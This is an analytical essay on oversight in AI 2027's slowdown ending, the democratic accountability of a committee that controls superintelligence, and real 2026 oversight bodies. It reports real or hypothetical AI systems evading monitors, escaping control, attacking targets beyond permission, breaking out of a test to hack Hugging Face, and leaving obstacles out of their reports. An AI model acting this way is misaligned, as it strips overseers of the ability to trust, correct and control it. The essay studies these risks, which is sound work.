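The members couldn't have used their record of constant approval to tell that something was wrong, since a committee with an excellent, honest adviser would also approve nearly everything. One of the safety cases shows that Agent-5 would always refuse malicious requests from bad actors, and a footnote confirms that this is true. But an AI that refuses to help terrorists can still have its own plans for taking over, so members who checked that safety case and found it correct might trust Agent-5 more than they should.

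### Harms's objections and the case for easier alignment

Harms finds the Oversight Committee plausible but objects to what happens after it votes to slow down. He writes that the slowdown ending "contains a lot of wildly optimistic miracles", and he considers the race ending the only realistic one.

Harms first doubts that the committee could shut Agent-4 down. Agent-4 would probably have read AI 2027 and know that a committee might try to shut it down, so he expects it to have escaped from its data centres as a precaution. The AI Futures Project thinks an escape is possible but unlikely, because somebody would eventually notice and the AI would lose the trust it was relying on. The project concedes that Agent-4 might escape if it found its successor hard to align, or if it expected a racing company to respond only with hasty fixes. In the project's follow-up scenario, which is closer to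 Harms's view, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it.

Harms also doubts that leaders would understand what they were told. Presidents are used to managing people, so he expects them to ask for better oversight rather than the fundamentally different kind of AI they need. He isn't firm about this, and thinks more technically minded leaders might be influential. But he expects most warnings to be ambiguous enough that people in power learn to ignore them. If so, the committee could receive good evidence and still not know what the AI was doing.

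His remaining objections are mostly political. He expects that a country that goes back to a weaker model would fall behind, and that both sides would cheat on any agreement. If both countries paused, people who wanted to go faster would take the models elsewhere. He doesn't see what would keep the world politically stable while the committee worked.

Only his objection about selecting AIs that look safe is strictly technical. Most of the others would still apply if alignment turned out to be easy.

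The AI Futures Project admits to "optimistic technical alignment assumptions", so the disagreement is over how optimistic they are. Harms suspects that he finds the ending even less realistic than the group does. In the scenario, OpenBrain gets from Safer-1 to Safer-4 in about six months, but co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios in July 2026 that he wanted such development to take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so". The group's 2026 plan allows what Rodriguez and Cox call "a cautious decade" for solving alignment.

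According to the AI Futures Project, most of the people it has spoken to at the leading AI companies disagree with both Harms and AI 2027. They don't expect to need a slowdown, because they think the AIs won't be misaligned. This account is second-hand, comes from a group that thinks these people are wrong, and doesn't include their reasons for expecting the AIs to be aligned.

The best argument for their view can start from AI 2027's own account of training. OpenBrain first succeeds in training Agent-3 to act like a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. The model goes wrong later, when more intense training rewards it for succeeding at difficult tasks and gradually distorts its concept of honesty. A company that kept rewarding honesty throughout might prevent this. Unlike an employer of humans, it could also rerun the training, compare thousands of copies and examine any part of the model.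 The AI Futures Project itself is uncertain about the result, and finds it quite plausible that even Agent-4 would care about people to some extent.

If this is right, the committee is in a better position but still can't tell much about what the AI is doing. Suppose only 10% of new models were misaligned, instead of half. After a model passed tests that were equally likely to be honest or dishonest, the chance that it was misaligned would be about 6%, not 35%. The members would be much safer, but mainly because alignment was easy, not because their tests were good. They would also have to know that alignment was easy, which the researchers disagree about.

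### What overseers could learn in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that its reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, has nearly thirty pages on this. It describes a substantial decline in monitorability compared with earlier models, as quoted in Infobae's Spanish-language news article *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026).

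OpenAI measures how well a model can change its written reasoning when told to. If a model does this easily, its reasoning is weaker evidence of what it is doing. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of cases with reasoning of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI also found that Astra can sometimes evade monitoring in tests.

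The decline is a problem for any plan that depends on readable reasoning. But OpenBrain makes Safer-1 readable by accepting a large loss of capability, which OpenAI didn't do with Astra, so the decline can't show that a company willing to accept that loss would fail. It does suggest that companies may not get readable reasoning without giving up some capability.

In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many serious warnings of misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. This could mean that Astra misbehaved half as often, or that it misbehaved just as often but the monitors, if they relied on its reasoning, had become half as good at spotting problems. Overseers of a superintelligence would find a fall in warnings just as hard to interpret, unless they had another way to measure how many problems they were missing.

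The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity tasks to test whether it would attack targets it had no permission to attack. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning often showed that it had recognised the limits of the task before going beyond them. It did this much less often when the testers stated the limits more explicitly. So independent testers can still learn useful things by reading an AI's reasoning. These testers could because they understood the task and knew which actions weren't allowed, which humans often wouldn't with Safer-4's research.

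Readable reasoning also helped people investigate a real incident. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led an independent investigation, said the work would have been much harder without transcripts of the agents' reasoning, Infobae reports. The investigators published their analysis by early September. A delay of several weeks was acceptable because the agents hadn't taken over anything that people couldn't take back. At the pace AI 2027 describes for September 2027, OpenBrain would make several years of research progress in those weeks.

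The White House's position in the treaty negotiations depends on an AI reporting its work accurately. OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, are a little worse at this. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that they were similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. Leaving out an obstacle is far less serious than concealing a secret treaty and may not be deliberate deception, but it still misleads anyone who relies on the report.

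OpenAI expects the problem to get worse. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control the reasoning they write. Models that are better at predicting text, and some with different designs, can do more without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, can increase its control over what it writes, as can training on other models' text. The researchers call both measures imperfect but conclude that models "will become harder to monitor" through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. This supports AI 2027's assumption that Safer-3 can't be both highly capable and readable, though a trend in today's models can't prove that a design with both qualities is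 impossible. OpenAI is also looking into monitoring models' internal activity directly.

What people outside a company know also depends on when insiders tell them. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist recalls seeing results in mid-2023 that made him confident the company could scale up models that reason. He and a colleague spent that night at the office wondering how to alert people to what this meant. The public first got to try such a model from OpenAI more than a year later, when the company released a preview of o1 in September 2024. Officials may have heard earlier, and an early research result is much less urgent than a finished superintelligence. But a similar delay in AI 2027 would cover everything from Agent-2 to Safer-3.

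Even overseers who find out in time need a way to act. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that OpenAI told two members of Congress it was developing "automated shutdown capabilities" for its models. An automatic shutdown could react much faster than a committee, which matters when an AI thinks at many times human speed. But somebody has to decide what should trigger it, and in AI 2027's race ending, Agent-5 would have helped design the trigger.

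## Whether the public could take control back, and how readers judged the danger

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the superintelligence obeys the committee, so the remaining question is whether anyone can make the committee accountable to the public. In 2028 Americans still have a press, courts, elections and a Congress, which can influence the committee but cannot give orders to its AI.

### The threat of a leak

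By March 2028, Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world, and the committee's members don't all support the same candidate. They can read each other's logs, so none of them can secretly ask it for help. Some members argue that the sitting government should get advice on which policies people want, since that would benefit the public as well as the government's chances of reelection. Others point out that the same argument applies to competing candidates. The committee eventually gives both major parties the same access.

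AI Futures Project attributes this decision partly to the idealism of some members and partly to an unspoken threat that someone would blow the whistle. The members expect Congress, the courts and the public to react badly if they learn that a committee chose the winner of an election.

A secret like that would be hard to keep. If each of twenty members independently had a 5% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one did would be 64%. For 200 staff with a 1% chance each, it would be 87%. People don't decide independently, though, and members would presumably hire staff they trusted. Five plotters who used AIs instead of staff would face only a 23% chance of exposure, again assuming 5% each.

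It's less clear that exposure would change who controls the AI. After the Agent-4 memo leaked in October 2027, AI topped Gallup's poll of the biggest problems facing the country for the first time. Some people wanted AI shut down, others wanted to race faster, and activists talked about basic income and open source. Congress passed a few Covid-style payments for displaced workers but gained no power itself, while the White House gained a share in running OpenBrain. A second leak exposing a rigged election might unite people better, because that is a simpler complaint than a possibly misaligned AI.

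A leak would also have to come early. In May 2028, the Pentagon gets first priority for new robots, but the robot army is still much smaller than human armies. If soldiers turned against a committee that had rigged an election that year, they might win. A few years later they probably wouldn't, and the committee's members would have much less to fear from a leak.

### The 2028 election

The Vice President is running to succeed the President. In March he trails badly and OpenBrain's net approval is around −20%, so he campaigns on the administration's record of preventing OpenBrain from creating dangerous superintelligence. In April, OpenBrain has a superintelligence. In May, the President announces it and the public gets a smaller version. Over the summer, the administration releases more information, the arms build-up slows and the treaty with China gets an enthusiastic welcome. By September,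 the Vice President leads by five points, and in November he wins easily.

In September, the opposition candidate has few backers on the committee, where the President sits alongside a number of his own allies. Enough members still vote to keep the election fair, so AI's involvement is mostly symmetric. If one candidate can have it write speeches, so can the other. If the President gets advice on handling a crisis, the opposition candidate gets the same advice and can try to stop him from taking credit for the ideas.

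Even with equal advice, the Vice President's campaign has more power, because the President can sign a treaty and choose when to release information, while the opposition can only comment. Incumbents have always had this advantage, but a superintelligent adviser probably makes it more valuable. The AIs also negotiated and designed the treaty that helped the Vice President recover, so only one side could use AI's largest contribution to the campaign. Smaller parties and independent candidates apparently get no access to the AI advisers.

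The public version of Safer-4 is a bigger problem because it has secret instructions to improve sentiment around AI. The instructions apparently don't favour a candidate. But voters are angry about AI, and one candidate belongs to the administration that pushed it forward, so making people like AI more would help him.

Even a small effect could matter. Suppose 60% of voters use the model, and talking with it moves 3% of those users from the opposition to the Vice President. His margin would grow by 3.6 points, most of his lead in September, because each switched vote adds one to his total and takes one from his opponent's. The 60% and 3% are illustrative, and in the story, he recovers because of the events of the summer.

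The opposition might struggle to discover the bias, because its superhuman campaign adviser comes from the committee and takes orders from it. An opposition strategist could ask the adviser whether the public version has hidden instructions, but the story leaves open whether it would answer truthfully.

### Whether Congress would be too slow

At town halls, people ask the Vice President who controls the AIs. He vaguely describes the committee as a panel of security experts and technocrats who know how to work with Safer-4, leaving out the President and the technology executives. His opponent demands more information and argues that Congress should control the AI, rather than an unelected committee. The Vice President replies that Congress would be much too slow in a fast-moving situation, and the public is mostly mollified.

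The Vice President is right if control means making the daily decisions, because a legislature of 535 people couldn't direct a cyberwar. But Congress could pass a law that determines who appoints the committee's members, who can remove them and what they have to report, and leave the daily decisions to others. Its laws already do this for the army and the Federal Reserve, though Congress doesn't direct battles or set interest rates. Congress can also act quickly when its members agree, as it did when it declared war on Japan the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

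The President's veto is probably a greater obstacle. He sits on the committee and would be signing away some of his own power. To override him, Congress would need two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Congress often gets its way by withholding money, but OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion by February 2028 and doesn't need much from the federal budget.

Someone would also have to enforce the law, and Fisher doubts legislators could do this without AI of their own. In a scenario also set in 2028, Carvao (2025) imagines AI legal agents paralysing the courts with appeals and counter-appeals, while a handful of oligarchs who control the most advanced AI bypass legislatures. A committee could delay an unfavourable ruling this way without using force or breaking its own rules, because filing appeals is legal.

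### Surrender or subvert

In the scenario, the committee has the hard power in 2028 but mostly leaves democratic politics alone. The AI Futures Project argues that this can't last. Sooner or later, people would realise how much power the committee has and demand that democratic institutions get it back. The committee would then have to surrender its power or use the AI to subvert or end democracy. The AI Futures Project considers both outcomes plausible. If the committee subverted democracy, it could probably stay in power indefinitely.

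The argument relies on people finding out who runs their country. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect them to, because intelligence would be so cheap that people could develop powerful AIs to investigate. The committee could prevent this by allowing the public only AIs that conceal the truth, but if it did so permanently, Kokotajlo and Lifland would count that as subverting democracy. This makes their claim partly true by definition. A committee that kept its power by hiding it wouldn't be a counterexample, because they would say it had already chosen to subvert democracy.

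The committee in the story seems to meet this standard at least partly. The public model has secret instructions in 2028. In 2029, the superintelligent advisers on people's phones do their best to answer honestly "except on certain topics", and the AI's skill at public relations smooths over a lot of dissent. The government also runs a superintelligent surveillance system, though it mostly uses it to fight real crime. The restricted topics might only be ones like bioweapons, but someone who asked their adviser who controls it couldn't easily tell whether that topic was restricted too.

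The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me*, a paper on AI and American democracy, is more pessimistic about what people would notice, arguing that without safeguards in federal law, AI makes power "illegible to the public" and erodes the critical reasoning that democracy depends on. Cheap AI could still help people investigate their government, as Kokotajlo and Lifland expect, if they could get it from someone the government didn't control. In AI 2027, the merger has closed OpenBrain's main American competitors, so it's unclear who could provide it.

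A third possibility is that people find out about the committee's power and don't demand anything. Americans have known for decades that their President alone can order a nuclear strike, and this has rarely decided an election. In the story, a vague answer at a town hall satisfies most voters in 2028. A year later they have a basic income, cures for many diseases and safe cities. A committee that openly kept its power and governed well might face little pressure for a long time, at least until its members quarrelled or had to choose successors.

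The AI Futures Project's argument that the committee might give up some power depends on disagreement among its members. Some may prefer a future in which power is widely shared. If their colleagues plotted against democracy, they could tell the press or Congress, and Congress would probably demand control for itself or another democratic body. Congress couldn't do much against AIs deployed throughout the government, industry and the military if they all opposed it. But if the committee were split, neither side would have sole control of the AIs, and Congress could have real influence. More members might then favour giving up some power, because they wouldn't want to defend the less democratic side in public.

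Something similar happened in Chile in 1988, when General Augusto Pinochet lost a referendum on extending his rule. He asked the other commanders in the junta for emergency powers, and they refused. The head of the air force had already told reporters that Pinochet had lost. But those commanders had their own forces, which Pinochet couldn't simply take over. The Oversight Committee's members share one AI, so a faction that gained sole command of it could ignore everyone else.

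Members also have reasons besides ambition to keep their power. People have often done something illegal or unethical while rising to the top, and they might fear that superintelligent investigators would find out once power was more widely shared. An amnesty could reduce that fear. The President can pardon federal crimes, though not state crimes or conduct that was unethical but legal.

Taking over might also be unusually easy. The AI could recommend a nonviolent plan with an extremely low risk of failure. In AI 2027, American and Chinese AIs help bring about a bloodless coup in China in 2030, after planning it for years. A plan for America might even preserve the appearance of democracy, if the AI could keep public opinion in line with what the committee wanted.

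Members who objected could lose their seats or votes, or settle for concessions. In another footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland give the example of a slightly larger share of power, which the recipients could pass on to larger groups. They concede that some such deals would be significantly democratic even if an elite kept much more power than everyone else. The committee could therefore end up somewhere between surrender and subversion.

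### Whether a larger group would care more about outsiders

The AI Futures Project would consider it progress if control passed from the committee to Congress, because a larger group is more likely to include a meaningful number of people who care about outsiders. How true this is depends on what counts as a meaningful number. Suppose each powerful person independently has a 10% chance of caring enough about outsiders to fight for them.

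| Size of the group | Chance that nobody cares | Chance that at least a quarter care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 35% | 7% |
| 20 | 12% | 4% |
| 535, as in Congress | Practically zero | Practically zero |

Congress would almost certainly include some people who care about outsiders, but almost certainly only a small minority. That minority may be enough to help outsiders materially. If AI makes resources enormously abundant, a few per cent of those resources could make everyone else rich, and the minority might get that much by bargaining. It probably couldn't stop the majority from dominating other countries.

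The best reason to prefer Congress is that its members have to win elections. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that if some people in Congress wanted to seize power, others might be able to delay them until the public could vote. But after November 2028, the next regular congressional election is in November 2030. By then in the story, China's government has fallen and countries are joining a world government under obvious American control. Delaying anyone for two years would be hard when events move that fast.

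Congress also answers only to Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population. The AI Futures Project hopes that power might eventually return "fully to the public", but the institutions it names would return it to the American public, and everyone else would still depend on the generosity of American voters.

### When the struggle would be over

According to the AI Futures Project, the members would probably fight over power well before the public noticed. Safer-4 could have foreseen all of this in 2028, so the main struggle would most likely have happened then. By 2030, the members would probably all know whether they had a stable grip on power, even if outsiders didn't.

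Acting early makes sense for them, but they might not have to fight. The open logs would let every member see the same forecast. If it showed that one faction would probably win, the others would have a reason to make a deal while they could still cause trouble. Such deals often fail because the winner can break them later. Safer-4 and its Chinese counterpart solve this problem for their treaty by designing Consensus-1 to enforce it. The committee could similarly have an AI enforce a transfer of power to Congress, but nobody in the story proposes this.

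If the struggle is over by the end of 2028, voters in that year's election choose a President while a committee they know almost nothing about decides whether their votes will matter in future.

### How Congress took over the atomic programme

In 1946, Congress took responsibility for nuclear technology, which a few people had controlled in secret during the Second World War. This is probably the closest American precedent for ending the committee's rule peacefully.

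During World War II, Congress paid for the atomic bomb mostly without knowing it. The army hid the cost in its budget, and only a few congressional leaders learned what the money was for, in 1944. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating military spending, asked about some of the project's plants in 1943, but dropped the matter when Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him to. Truman got a full briefing only after he became President in April 1945.

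In May 1945, Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise the President on atomic policy. Its eight members included Stimson, officials from the Navy and State departments, and the leaders of wartime science. Four physicists advised the committee, and it consulted executives from companies that had built the plants. On 1 June, it recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Later that month, one member, Under Secretary of the Navy Ralph Bard, wrote a memo arguing for a warning, but the policy didn't change.

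Like the Oversight Committee, the Interim Committee was small, secret and unelected. But it only gave advice and was meant to be temporary. Its members expected Congress to create a permanent body after the war and had a bill drafted for that purpose.

That bill would have let military officers run the programme. Many of the scientists who had worked on the bomb campaigned against the bill, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced an alternative that put civilians in charge. Truman came to support civilian control and signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. The Act created a commission of five civilians, whom the President appointed and the Senate confirmed. It also created a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives, and required the commission to keep that committee "fully and currently informed".

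The Act is good evidence against the Vice President's claim that Congress would be too slow. Congress chose the kind of people who would run the reactors, gave itself a right to information and left the daily work to the commission. The Act also supports the AI Futures Project's suggestion that dissenting insiders can help move power to a larger group.

But the larger group did not treat outsiders noticeably better. The Act cut off most cooperation with Britain, which had helped to develop the bomb. The President still decided whether to use atomic weapons, and the public learned little about them because the Act made most of the information secret by default. In 1949, a majority of the commission and all of its main scientific advisers opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, partly because it could kill so many civilians. McMahon, who by then chaired the joint committee in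 Congress, pushed hard for it, and Truman approved the weapon in January 1950.

The comparison also fails in ways that make the Oversight Committee look more dangerous. The public learned about the atomic bomb in August 1945, and the war that had justified the secrecy ended within weeks. The programme needed more than 100,000 workers, and its scientists could quit, give speeches and lobby Congress. In AI 2027, AIs do nearly all the research, and they won't lobby unless they are told to. Superintelligence could also be used to write campaign speeches, find out opponents' secrets and replace officials who refuse orders, while an atomic bomb is nearly useless in domestic politics.

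The legislation took almost a year from the bombing of Hiroshima. If Congress took as long after the President announced superhuman AI in May 2028, it would finish in the spring of 2029. By then, the new chips would probably have replaced the old ones in both countries, and Consensus-1 would be enforcing the treaty regardless of what Congress wanted. The Interim Committee also had no means of resisting a law, so the precedent can't show how a group with such means would behave.

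### How dangerous readers found the ending

The AI Futures Project describes the outcome more harshly in its summary than in its story. In the summary, it calls the outcome a committee takeover and describes a superintelligence that gives the members extremely good advice on furthering their own goals. It adds that the members "thankfully" mostly use their power well, but gives no reason why they had to.

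Kokotajlo and Lifland's comparison with C. S. Lewis's Conditioners is also quite severe. In the race ending, the Conditioners are Agent-4 and its Chinese counterparts, which shape the future after killing nearly everyone, while in the slowdown ending they are the committee. Lewis thought that people who could choose what all later generations valued would have only their own impulses left to guide the choice. On this view, even a kind committee would wrong the people who came after it by denying them any chance to choose differently.

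*The AI Race We're Not Prepared to Lose Or Win* (2025), a blog post, objects to how such a committee would get its power. The blogger worries that society is about to give unprecedented power to whoever reaches advanced AI first, without any serious democratic debate about the terms. This is one person's view, but it fits AI 2027 well, since voters there get an election a year after the committee forms and the Vice President still won't tell them who sits on it.

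The best argument for accepting the ending is that people survive and mostly live well. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the long-run outcome to be very positive for most people, compared with what those people expected in 2025. The reviewer for Inference Magazine calls the slowdown the "better" scenario, but he puts the word in quotation marks, so it is unclear how much he likes it. He notes that power centralises among those who control or own the AI, while most people receive a basic income for minimal work.

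Whether the committee's rule is better than extinction depends on how bad it could get. Suppose extinction scores 0 and a free, prosperous future scores 100. If the worst the committee would do is keep people comfortable but powerless, which might score 30, its rule is better than extinction however unlikely the good future is. If it might create a permanent and cruel dictatorship that scores −100, its rule is better only if the chance of the good future is above 50%. Such a dictatorship is plausible because rulers with completely loyal AIs wouldn't need to listen to the law, the public or even their former allies, whereas past dictators depended on people who could desert them.

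The story may not give enough reason to expect the committee to behave well. Harms, writing for MIRI, calls the slowdown ending "an exercise in hope", which he thinks is fine as long as readers know it. Inference Magazine's reviewer complains that the bad outcomes in AI 2027 depend on irresponsible leaders. But the good outcome also requires unusually responsible leaders, and in November 2027 some of them were fantasising about taking over the world.

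In 2028, even a selfish committee member has reasons to keep the election fair, because the members can read each other's logs, support different candidates, and fear a leak. Those reasons get weaker as robots replace soldiers and AIs replace officials. By 2030, the committee's good behaviour depends much more on its members' characters, and the story contains little evidence that those characters have improved.

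The AI Futures Project doesn't want anyone to rely on this. Axios reports that the group's 2026 plan treats concentrated AI power as a safety problem, along with loss of control of AI and massive job loss. Larsen called the current path a "really scary status quo".

Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic quoted in Inference Magazine's review, thinks AI 2027 itself may do harm. She says it makes scary outcomes seem unavoidable and buries the points at which people could act, and that this makes those outcomes more likely. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote it, deny that they are trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and say they hope that what they depict doesn't happen. Their reply addresses their motives but not her concern about the scenario's effect on readers.

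She has a point about the committee, because the story passes quickly over several chances to make it more accountable. After the leak in October 2027, Congress could have tried to give it a legal basis and a duty to report. OpenBrain's employees, who saved their chief executive's job, could also have demanded a published Spec. The executives of the trailing companies could have made outside oversight a condition of the November merger, when the President still needed their consent.

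## How real oversight bodies compare with the committee

Real companies and governments have had to answer some of the questions that AI 2027 leaves open about its committee. Eight matter most. What is the body's legal basis? Who appoints its members? Who can remove them? How does it vote? Who may change the AI's Spec? Who sees the logs of how people use the AI? Which outsiders must it tell about its decisions? When does its mandate end?

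The answers matter more when the body has more power. Leaders can ignore a body that only advises. A body that can block a release can keep a dangerous model away from the public, but the company may still use it internally. A body that commands the AI can put it to work on anything. The Oversight Committee does all three. It advises the President on China, decides whether OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, and gives the superintelligence its orders. In the real world, some bodies advise and others can block releases, while the companies' managers still command the models.

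### An accord with six companies

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks point out in *AISN #83* (2026) that Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the accord covers the models these companies already sell.

The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the one-page accord, which commits each company to four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and use, particularly for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure they don't hack other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator checks it independently. An independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure someone fixes the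 problems.

The accord creates six separate committees instead of a joint one. Officials have no seats on them, and no company has a say in how another runs its AI. The accord therefore avoids the merger that gives the fictional committee most of its power. But it doesn't address the danger that a company's leaders could misuse their AI. The first layer covers a model's capabilities and alignment. An auditor who searched for secret loyalties might find one, but the accord doesn't require anyone to search.

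According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed at a meeting with officials on 3 December to form the internal teams and hire the external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "aim to" have the board committees meet by 31 January, four months after the signing. In AI 2027, the White House creates the Oversight Committee and the committee votes on Agent-4 within a month. Four months is a reasonable time to set up a permanent system, but a crisis this winter could arrive before some of the committees have met.

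The signatories mostly defend the accord as a beginning. Zuckerberg called it "a start" and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it a way "to win safely", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them. The signatories also accept in the text that turning the four layers into law may make sense later. The best argument for the accord is probably its speed, because six competitors have agreed to the same structure, while a law would take longer and might never pass.

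The accord has no penalties. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, told the BBC that it lets companies "define what counts as safety", and Jeannie Paterson of the University of Melbourne warned that self-regulation could produce only minimal safeguards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Two companies could therefore both pass their audits even if one had a much more dangerous model.

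Financial auditing gives some idea of what can go wrong. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year, after Andersen had approved accounts that hid debts. In 2002, Congress made independent directors responsible for hiring auditors and created a public board to inspect the auditors. The accord has independent directors but nobody to inspect the auditors.

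Also on 3 December, the Justice Department issued guidance on how prosecutors will judge the compliance programmes of businesses that build or use AI. It emphasises limits on automated authority, continuous monitoring and independent testing, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026). A company that neglected the accord and skipped its audits might therefore face harsher treatment if someone there had broken the law.

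However, the same department is bringing its AI cases under central control. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes a task force led by people the Attorney General designates. At its request, prosecutors should notify it when they want to open an AI investigation and again before they seek charges. This is an ordinary way to keep prosecutors from interfering with each other's cases, but it would also make it easier for a President to protect a company he had come to depend on, as the President in AI 2027 depends on OpenBrain.

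### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a government body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, will lead the force and that it will consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups and AI companies.

The White House didn't publish the Force's powers with the announcement. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from a copy of the charter that the Wall Street Journal and Politico saw, according to UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*, which relays a Deutsche Welle report. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the vice chairs as Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, a defence official; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's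 personnel office. Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, while David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside.

Clayton brings the number of named officials to six, within the range of five to ten that AI 2027 gives for the government side of its enlarged committee. No AI executive is on the reported list, so the Force looks like the government half of the fictional committee. If a White House needed officials for a joint body quickly, it would probably start with these people.

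For now, the Force only advises. It has 120 days to send Trump and his chief of staff a report, due in the first half of February 2027. According to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), the Force adopted the charter at its first meeting and asked the President's science advisers to study three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability". That area could include who commands a powerful AI, but it could equally mean only that companies should keep their models under control.

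The Force has also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But its charter only proposes to examine whether the law should require companies to report security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. Until Congress passes such a law, it's unclear what the Force could do to a company that didn't report an incident, apart from complaining to the President. In AI 2027, OpenBrain also obeys the committee mainly to avoid displeasing the President.

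Clayton may give the companies a larger role by letting them set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. The idea would be familiar to Clayton, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020. American stockbrokers have such an organisation, FINRA, which can fine them or bar them from the industry because federal law requires most brokers to join and the commission approves its rules. If no law required AI companies to join their organisation, a company that disliked a decision could leave.

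Members of Congress have objected that the Force has no basis in law. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that it lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would lead to concrete protections or serve as public relations. Both are Democrats, but several influential Republican senators reportedly didn't know about the plan before it was announced.

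The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will soon be able to subpoena officials and executives, so they could investigate the Force without Republican votes. But they are 31 representatives and eleven senators short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so they would need Republican votes to impose a law on the Force that Trump opposed.

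They also disagree about who should investigate. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, hadn't ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both houses, like the one that oversaw the atomic programme after 1946. He lost the leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't taken a position on a joint committee.

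### OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024 with Sam Altman, the chief executive, as a member. In September 2024, Altman left and OpenAI made it an independent committee of four directors, led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the committee would belong to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. Kolter sits on the foundation's board and can observe the company's board meetings, but he is not a member of the company's board.

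This is considerably more than the Super Intelligence Force can do, and more than the researchers in AI 2027 could do when they wanted OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4. But power over releases may not cover their case, because OpenBrain hadn't released Agent-4 and had no need to. If a real company kept its best model for its own research, a committee with this power might never have to decide about it. The agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an OpenAI test, which is another reason to think the serious danger can come before a release.

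It's also hard to judge how the committee uses its power. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. MercoPress relays a BBC report that OpenAI cancelled a model's release over safety concerns the day before the accord, but doesn't mention whether the committee pushed for this or OpenAI's managers decided by themselves.

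Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company described publicly in September 2023, has less direct power. It holds a special class of shares that lets its trustees choose some of Anthropic's directors, and over time a majority of them, but it can't order the company to do anything. The trustees own no shares for their own benefit, serve one-year terms and elect their successors. If they had chosen a majority of the board, those directors could replace the chief executive, but they wouldn't have to follow the trustees' instructions.

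Anthropic argues that directors who answer only to shareholders might neglect the company's effects on everyone else, and that trustees with no financial interest can appoint directors who will weigh those effects alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic calls the trust an experiment and designed it so that a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent.

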